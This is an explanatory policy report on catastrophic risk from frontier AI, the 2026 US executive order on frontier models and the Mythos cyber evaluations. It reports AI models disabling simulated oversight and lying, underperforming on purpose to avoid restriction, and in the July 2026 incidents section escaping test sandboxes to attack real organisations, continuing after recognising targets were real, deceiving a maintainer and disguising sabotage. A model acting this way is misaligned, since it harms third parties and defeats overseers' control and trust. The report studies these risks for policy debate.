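# Catastrophic risk from frontier AI and the dispute over approval without standards or deadlines

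## What an approval regime is and what critics say it needs

An approval regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement, legal or informal, in which a developer waits for a government's agreement before releasing a model. Many countries have long had such regimes for medicines and aircraft. The United States had none for AI until June 2026, when federal officials began restricting the most capable models case by case, first Anthropic's and then one of OpenAI's. No statute required them to do this, and the White House denies that it approves anything. Many of the critics agree with the officials that the danger is serious but object to how the officials make their decisions.

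### Frontier models and the harm they could do

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text or computer code, whereas older systems did one job. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. As newer models surpass it, a model can stop being a frontier model within a year without changing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build such models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

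In this dispute, catastrophic risk means the chance of mass death, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control over AI. The broadest public survey of the evidence is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. It treats risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity, so an unlikely event can still deserve attention.

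The plainest case is misuse, where someone deliberately uses a model to do harm. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of breaking into computer networks, with humans stepping in only at the critical decisions. If attacks no longer needed those humans, the number of attackers would not limit the number of attacks.

A malfunction occurs when a system fails to work as its developer or user intended, without anyone meaning harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. One bad answer is not a catastrophe, but a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and other sectors, and a fault in one of them can spread through everything built on it.

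Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, though they add that a person could also direct a system to escape control. Their evidence comes from laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Their survey covers evidence up to December 2025, and they judged that the systems of that time could not cause loss of control. Experts disagreed about the future, with some finding the idea implausible and others taking human extinction seriously. The judgement about existing systems is now dated, because the length of task that AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months, and the Center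 for American Progress later pointed to numerous disclosed incidents of "rogue model hacking".

Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, while the worst loss-of-control scenarios are still inferred from experiments and trends. A government that wants to guard against both has to act on much weaker evidence for loss of control.

### Four kinds of control

Approval before release is the strongest tool a government has, because it can keep a dangerous model from the public altogether. It also does the most harm when the reviewer is wrong or slow, because it holds up harmless models too.

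Disclosure leaves the release decision with the developer but requires it to report what it tested, what it found and how it plans to contain the risk. The aim is to inform outsiders, who mostly do not know how a model did on the developer's internal tests. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which are developers' own plans for testing and containing severe risks. The weakness of disclosure is that a developer can report an alarming result and still release the model.

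In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company or a model conforms to some standard, policy or plan. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and one of the sharpest critics of the June restrictions, wants to rely on audits. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he proposes that the government certify private auditors, who would check each laboratory against its own safety framework. Auditors who assess the company don't have to start again with every model, but they still need a document to check it against, and a company that faithfully follows a weak plan will pass.

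Under liability, courts make whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. The prospect of paying gives developers a reason to be careful, and they do not need permission beforehand. Bengio and colleagues doubt how well this suits AI, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice and because responsibility is spread over the developer, the firm that built the application, the firm that deployed it and the user. A simpler problem is that a catastrophe could cause more damage than any company is able to pay for.

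The case for approval is therefore strongest where a mistake cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall it. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off. That doesn't repair harm already done, but it makes releasing a model, monitoring it and withdrawing it if necessary a serious alternative to requiring approval before release.

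### The parts of a technical standard

A technical standard specifies in writing what to test, how to test it, and what result is good enough. For example, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 208, the American rule on protecting people in a crash, covers passenger cars and light trucks below a set weight. That weight limit is its trigger threshold, the measured cutoff that brings a product under review. The test method is to belt instrumented dummies into the vehicle and crash it into a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles an hour. For a dummy the size of an average man, the pass mark is an injury score of no more than 700, calculated from sensors in the dummy's head.

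A manufacturer can read all of this before it designs the car. The standard also doesn't depend on an approval regime. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against it and the regulator checks afterwards, whereas European authorities approve a type of car before it goes on sale.

Each part is harder to supply for AI. Some governments have used the amount of computing power spent on training as a trigger threshold, because it is easy to count. Developers now gain much of their models' capability by letting them compute for longer when they answer, so a count of training computation can miss a dangerous model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, uses a capability threshold instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classified benchmark of cyber capability is to determine which systems count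 as "covered frontier models". Crossing such a threshold does not show that a system is unsafe, just as a car's weight can determine whether it needs a crash test without showing that the car is unsafe.

The test methods are less repeatable than crash tests. Evaluators give a model tasks from a dangerous field, or they form a "red team" that attacks its safeguards and looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past them. The results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues report that outside researchers added supporting software to some models and found greater cyber capabilities than tests before release had measured. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual after being told that a high score would restrict their deployment. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently in emissions tests, but engineers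 had written software to make them do so.

Then someone has to choose a pass mark, either for the model (how much it can help a novice make a pathogen) or for its safeguards (how long they hold out against a skilled attacker). In 2025 several developers could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. Whether that test result is a pass or a fail depends on the mark, and the companies had set their own. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking such decisions before release.

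There is also no finished standard to adopt. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and address systems with narrow purposes. They also report a lack of stable scientific consensus. Today's science can supply only part of the standard that critics demand, and any version that reflected it accurately would need frequent revision.

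### Two timelines

People who complain about "the deadline" may mean either a review deadline or a date for the standard. A review deadline is the time within which the reviewer must decide on a particular model, with a stated consequence for missing it. A date for the standard is the day by which the rules of the test will exist.

The June order sets two time periods, one that recurs with every covered model and one that ran only once. The first provides for government access to a new model for up to 30 days before the developer passes it to other trusted partners. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that earlier drafts had set this period at 90 days. The second gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to produce the benchmark and the framework for using it. The 30-day period is not quite a review deadline, because it allows the government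 to examine a model but does not require it to reach a verdict by the end.

The distinction between standards and deadlines matters because a government can provide one without the other. A reviewer who answers every developer within a month but has no written test is guessing. If the test is excellent but the reviewer has no deadline, a developer may meet every requirement and still wait. Officials restricted Anthropic's models on June 12, seven weeks before the framework was due.

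A review deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer misses it. If the model is then approved automatically, an overworked office will let dangerous models through, but if it is refused, the office has little reason to hurry. Neither rule suits a catastrophic risk well, and the least bad compromise may be a deadline that the reviewer can extend once, for written reasons.

### Three complaints

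Critics object that the American restrictions were imposed without expertise, a standard or a deadline. Each of these gaps can make a decision arbitrary, meaning that it depends on something other than the danger, such as who was in the meeting or the company's relationship with officials. Even when the danger is real, an arbitrary reviewer can stop the wrong model, or stop the right one without ever saying what would make it safe.

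Critics also question whether the government has the expertise and resources to review frontier models. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes of the "evisceration and politicization" of the agencies that must now do the testing. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported a voluntary review but called it an open question whether CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had the resources. They noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. According to SmarterX's summary, Ball complains that almost nobody who sets AI policy in government has worked at a frontier laboratory. A reviewer who cannot tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one has to rely on whatever information he receives, or on the claims of the developer or its rival. He can therefore block a safe model, or approve a dangerous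 one because its developer is persuasive.

Ball's main complaint is the lack of standards. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for release. His earlier *Leviathan Waking* (2026) made the same point with an invented country that has drug companies but no drug regulator. When a new medicine puts a few patients in hospital, the government bans it indefinitely without making clear whether it wants a cure for that side effect, a cure for all side effects, or an apology, so the company has nothing to work towards.

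Without a set standard for approval, nobody can compare two decisions, so nobody can tell a justified refusal from a vindictive one. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The progressive Center for American Progress says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but describes a hypothetical in which officials give one party's national committee early access to a model and refuse it to the other's.

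There are good reasons to keep test questions secret. Questions that leak into training data inflate scores, and the details of a biological test can themselves be hazardous. But these reasons don't justify hiding the subjects tested or the score needed to pass.

In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, author of the newsletter thezvi, expected the White House to choose what was released, to whom and "on what schedule". Delay is unusually expensive for a frontier developer. Ball argues that laboratories earn back the cost of training in the first few months of broad availability, before competitors catch up. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he says that every week of delay shortens that period. Without a deadline, an official can therefore do much of the damage of a refusal just by waiting, and the developer has no decision to appeal.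 Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, though he said the views were his own. His forecast that the approach would break the industry within three to six months was never properly tested, because OpenAI's restricted model was on general release in about two weeks.

The White House responds to these criticisms by denying that an approval regime exists. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that release decisions rest with the companies. That may be true in law, but a developer that has just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market will feel pressure to comply with a request. An approval regime that exists only in practice needs rules for the same reasons as one established in law.

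The missing standard is probably the most harmful of the faults. A written standard lets a few specialists do the hard thinking once so that less specialised staff can apply it, and it defines what reviewers must finish by a deadline. But the government is short of the experts needed to write one.

### April to December 2026

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and on June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced their withdrawal. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that a broad launch would follow the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the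 White House said on August 4 it would keep its review framework private. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits that six companies signed on September 29. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said on December 3 that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027.

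## Claude Mythos Preview and the case for government control

Anthropic restricted its own model two months before the US government imposed any restrictions. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had in a few weeks found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an outsider crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

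To take advantage of a software flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a working way to use the flaw to do something unauthorised. Anthropic's researchers worried most about the model's skill at developing exploits, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls it one of the main reasons for avoiding a general release. The paper reports results on two academic benchmarks built from flaws that developers had already patched. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control on 21 of them, and no other model reached that level on any of them under the same conditions. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, it succeeded 157 times with a two-hour limit and some standard defences switched off, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Anthropic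 ran its own models on both benchmarks, though the academics who created ExploitBench verified the results.

Anthropic withheld the model because it could not yet reliably detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first. On May 22, it wrote in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. The decision therefore depended on the safeguards as well as the model's abilities, and Anthropic expected to reverse it once the safeguards improved.

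Anthropic gave selected defenders access in the meantime through Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The programme was meant to give people who fix software a head start over people who attack it, but it also let one company choose who could defend themselves first. SC Media, citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of outsiders had got around the restriction and reached the model through a vendor, although Anthropic said the breach had not affected its own systems.

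### What independent tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within the British government, tested Mythos Preview before deployment. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that it completed more than 85% of the institute's easier "apprentice" tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

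UK AISI also built a simulated corporate network, called "The Last Ones", to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack rather than separate challenges. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

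The simulated network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. A small hospital with an overworked IT department may resemble the simulation more closely than a large bank does.

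Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each completed The Last Ones three times. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's partners had the stronger version from the start. A reviewer who relied on the first round of tests would therefore have judged a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners were using.

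UK AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the revised trend. The margin is unknown because the institute had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

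Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. It was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Glasswing had also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, with the clearest advance in building exploits and a smaller one in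 sorting real flaws from false alarms.

### From a dangerous model to government control

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), urges policymakers to treat Claude Mythos Preview as a national security risk that needs urgent action. A serious risk does not by itself justify government control, because courts and insurers handle many such risks tolerably well. The case for control also requires that the harm could be vast, that the developer would bear little of it, that it could come too fast for lawsuits to help, and that outsiders cannot see it coming.

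### The size of the harm

Banks, hospitals and power grids share much of their software, so a single flaw can expose many of them at once. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs around $500 billion a year worldwide, though it concedes that the figure is hard to estimate. If a model made skilled attacks cheap, that cost could rise much higher, and an attack on a hospital or a power supply can kill people.

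But defenders gain from the same model, and in the long run may gain more. They can search their own code before they ship it, and once everyone has installed a fix, no attacker can use that flaw again. By late May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

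Repairs are slower. By the same date, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, so that count makes the maintainers look slower than they were. Still, several told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Users must then install each patch, and until they do, an attacker with an equally capable model has many flaws to choose from. This is a good reason to release such a model in stages, starting with the people who write the patches, but not to keep it from everyone.

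In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people expected attackers with AI to move faster than the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, SC Media UK reported, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The episode is evidence that serious flaws do not always end in disaster, but it is weaker evidence that there was little to fear, because some large sites had taken precautions.

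### Who bears the loss

If a criminal used a model to shut down a chain of hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the damage. The developer might suffer some damage to its reputation and perhaps lose a lawsuit. A company that counts only its own losses will spend less on safeguards than the people at risk would want.

No law required Anthropic to give up general sales of its best model or to offer $100 million in credits, so reputation or conviction can evidently restrain a developer. But the public is still at risk from the least careful company that has a dangerous model, and Anthropic expected many companies to have one soon. A developer that holds back while a competitor sells will lose customers, and attackers will use the competitor's model. A rule that binds all the developers in a country removes that disadvantage for the careful ones.

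### Speed, and how long a restriction lasts

A lawsuit comes only after the damage, often years later, and the attackers may be anonymous or abroad. The prospect of paying can make a developer more careful beforehand, but that incentive stops growing once the possible damage exceeds what the developer owns, because it can't lose more than that.

Speed may be a reason to act before release, but it also limits what that action can achieve. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months. Ball, in *What Should Be Done*, notes that the computing power needed to train a model with a given capability keeps falling, and that this will happen with Mythos too. American rules also do not bind a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights. Weaker models can already do some of what Mythos Preview does. Epoch AI cites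 a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

If small and older models find flaws nearly as well as a new one, withholding the new model keeps little from attackers. But in the spring of 2026 Mythos Preview was far better than those models at developing exploits, so attackers without it lacked a real capability. Restricting such a model delays attackers by some months, and the value of that delay depends on how many flaws defenders repair in the meantime. A government that restricts a model without helping to speed up repairs wastes much of that time.

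### What outsiders can see

The public learned what Mythos Preview could do because Anthropic chose to announce it, and UK AISI, a government institute, needed the company's cooperation to test it early. This voluntary arrangement arguably worked well, since AISI published detailed results, including the model's failures. But it depended on the developer's willingness to be examined, and a company with something to hide could decline.

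The cryptography findings of December 2026 are a harder case. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but both brought forward their own move to newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The findings do not affect those standards. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid after a briefing from the Americans.

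Secrecy is sensible here, but it leaves everyone who depends on the affected algorithms relying on two companies and a few officials. This is a reason to have people in government who can check such a claim. The case also shows a gap in any rule about releases, because these models found something dangerous while they were still inside the laboratory. Ball makes the related point that outsiders can see little of what happens when laboratories use their best models internally to build the next ones.

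### The incidents of July 2026

So far the danger has been people using models to carry out attacks. In July 2026 three organisations discovered or disclosed that models being tested had attacked systems that were not meant to be part of the test.

OpenAI came forward first, disclosing on July 21 that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). According to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, the models were trying to get the answers to a benchmark. A later investigation found that the campaign had lasted more than four days and reached accounts on four other services. OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had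 behaved (OpenAI, 2026).

Hugging Face's defenders first tried a model from a leading American laboratory, but its cyber guardrails got in their way. Fortune (2026) reports that they used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He has a point, at least about safeguards that don't distinguish defenders from attackers. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access that blocks qualifying security professionals less often.

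OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, the model extracted login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. In a later, wider review, Anthropic counted four incidents.

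Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. This explains much of what happened, but in each of the four runs that hit the worst-affected organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real and continued anyway. In a different test, a newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

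UK AISI had its own incident the same month. To measure models' full capabilities, it had given them internet access and switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse. Thubron reports that in 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and tried to trick the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

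Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though less prominently. When Anthropic ran replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0 to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The tendency evidently varies widely between models, and a reviewer who tests only a model's capabilities will miss it.

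UK AISI had seen a hint of this in the earlier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes tests in which Mythos Preview did not start sabotaging its work unprompted. When testers placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors and often tried to disguise what it was doing.

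These incidents fall well short of the permanent loss of control that some researchers fear. UK AISI cut off the models within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic. But the incidents involved real targets, whereas until July most of the evidence for such behaviour came from staged experiments.

These accidents also complicate the case for approval before release. All of them happened during tests, so a rule about releases would not have prevented them. A government that demands more testing also creates more opportunities for such accidents, and one of the three organisations that had them was a government tester.

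### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons is mostly less direct than the evidence on cyberattacks. The cyber tests recorded completed attacks on simulated networks, while the developers in Bengio and colleagues' survey said only that they could not rule out their models helping novices with biological weapons. A novice with good advice also still needs materials and laboratory skill. But nobody can patch the human body's vulnerabilities the way Mozilla patches Firefox's, so a government has reason to act on thinner evidence about biology.

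Ball expects biosecurity to require an "immense effort" from the administration, much of it outside the AI models. He wants companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, better systems for detecting outbreaks, and rigorous safeguards on AI. Unlike American decisions about which models to release, screening would also help against someone who used an old textbook or a foreign model.

### The sceptical case

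In November 2025 the Trump administration circulated a draft executive order against state AI laws. The draft described California's new AI disclosure law as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, quotes another passage that attributes such laws to a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The administration was accusing companies of stirring up alarm to win rules that suit them and burden their competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* shows that neither passage is in the order Trump signed.

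Calling the risk "speculative" was easier to defend in November 2025, when the draft circulated, than it is now. No model had yet taken over UK AISI's simulated network from start to finish. Even then, the law the draft attacked mainly required companies to disclose their plans, which is a modest response to a risk that might turn out to be imaginary. Seven months later, Ball, who had worked in the same White House, called the dismissive attitude a mistake.

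The suspicion about motives is more reasonable. Anthropic sells the models it warns about, and announcing that a product is too dangerous to release is also good advertising. Much of the public evidence, both alarming and reassuring, comes from the developers. However, UK AISI sells no models, and its results support Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview was a real advance. A warning can be true even if it serves the developer's interests. The suspicion is more relevant to the remedy, because an expensive approval process would burden small developers most, and large ones might quietly welcome it.

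A sceptic can also accept every test result and still doubt that catastrophe follows. Epoch AI acknowledges that the launch of GPT-5.5, which matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, led to no cyber catastrophe. Countries have lived through waves of criminal hacking without licensing software. Predicting mass death from the evidence of 2026 requires assuming that attackers would want it, that defences at the most important sites would fail, and that defenders with similar models would react too late. Each assumption is plausible, but the tests measured none of them. The evidence is much better for economic damage, which also counts as catastrophic if it is large enough.

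### Which kind of control

Someone who accepts all four claims still has to choose a remedy. If outsiders cannot see the danger, the most direct remedy is to require developers to disclose their results and admit testers. If developers bear too little of the loss, a government can require them to carry insurance, at least for losses an insurer could cover. Staged access and money for maintainers would help with the slow pace of repairs, and Glasswing supplied some of both without a government order. The July incidents call for rules on containing models during tests, and those rules would have to apply to government laboratories too.

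Approval before release also requires that the reviewer can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and that the harm prevented outweighs what is lost by waiting. The record on reviewers' ability is mixed, because UK AISI's careful tests covered an early version of the model and soon ran out of tasks that were hard enough. Ball argues that a government that holds a model back also delays the work that would make it safer to release, because developers learn how to set safeguards from large-scale use by real people, which they cannot reproduce in a laboratory.

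## Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished review framework

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on May 21, 2026, about six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, and signed a revised version in private on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared the two texts and found two notable differences. The signed order cut the period of government access to a new model from 90 days to 30, after some in industry had pushed for 14, and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the drafting agencies had to consult.

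Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won a battle but "lost the war", because Trump later signed practically the same document. The shorter period reduces the delay that a developer risks, but the result of a review is no easier to predict because the order contains no test that a model has to pass.

### Section 3, clause by clause

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long, and much of it is about defending government networks and fixing software flaws. Section 3 covers new models and assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to create a test and a framework for using it.

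Clause (a) covers a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The wording leaves it unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to mean the director does both, and objects that nobody outside the process could catch the director's mistakes.

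The order covers models based only on their cyber capability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would fall outside it if the model were poor at hacking. Cyberattacks are a sensible place to start because the evidence is most direct there and the NSA knows most about them, but this criterion is much too narrow to define the models that could cause a catastrophe.

Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework. Developers could ask whether a model under development is covered and give the government access to it before releasing it "to other trusted partners". They could also work with officials to choose which partners receive it early.

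The 30 days come before a developer releases a model to its partners, but many accounts wrongly place them before public release. The introduction to the think tank CNAS's commentary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a plan to vet models 30 days before their release to the public, and Forlini also wrote of public release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reads the clause correctly and calls the arrangement a "preview before the preview". If the order had existed in April, the 30 days would have come before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners. The review would have delayed the people who patch software, while the public was not going to get the model anyway. The order also sets no limit on the time between release to partners and release to everyone else, so a developer that follows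 every step may wait much longer than 30 days to release a model publicly.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That is accurate, but it barely restricts the president, who already needed a power granted by Congress to impose such a requirement. Section 5 also leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them, export control, against Anthropic.

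The Congressional Research Service points out that the voluntary scheme will leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find dangers.

### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant, accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle. She proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

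De Mooy begins with what makes a model covered. She would keep some technical detail secret but publish the categories of capability and the standard of evidence, so that a developer could predict before training ended whether its model would face review. The order does provide for a trigger threshold, though a secret one, but it does not describe any result, for a covered model or its safeguards, that would satisfy the officials.

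The order doesn't require a verdict, and it doesn't say when the 30 days for review start, whether officials may extend them or what happens when they end. De Mooy wants release to be the default unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. Release is already the default on paper, because a voluntary scheme can't stop a developer from releasing its model at any time, even during the 30 days. Her rule would still help in practice, because officials who wanted more time would have to ask for it in writing and name the law that allowed it.

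Her third question is who gets early access, and by what criteria. In early August, De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access and found no published criteria for choosing them. Section 2 of the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities only as examples of operators that might receive covered models. A bank inside the programme can find and repair its flaws before a competitor outside has seen the model, so the choice of organisations probably deserves as much attention as the 30 days. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

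De Mooy also wants a developer that believes the officials are wrong to have written reasons, a specified way out of a restriction and an appeal to a different authority. The order provides none of these. Under section 5(c), it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Presidents routinely include this clause in executive orders, so it isn't a sign of bad faith, but it means a developer can't rely on the order to challenge a review in court.

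The order requires no public reports. De Mooy proposes publishing yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided, and promptly announcing any restriction. If the reviewers failed to report, an inspector general or Congress would have to be notified.

These questions are mostly about procedure. None is directly about what result is good enough, although De Mooy would tie each decision to published standards, which someone would first have to write.

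### What leaked in August

On August 3 a White House official said that the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so policymakers and other observers had expected to read it. The official replied that the administration would not "broadcast" everything unclassified.

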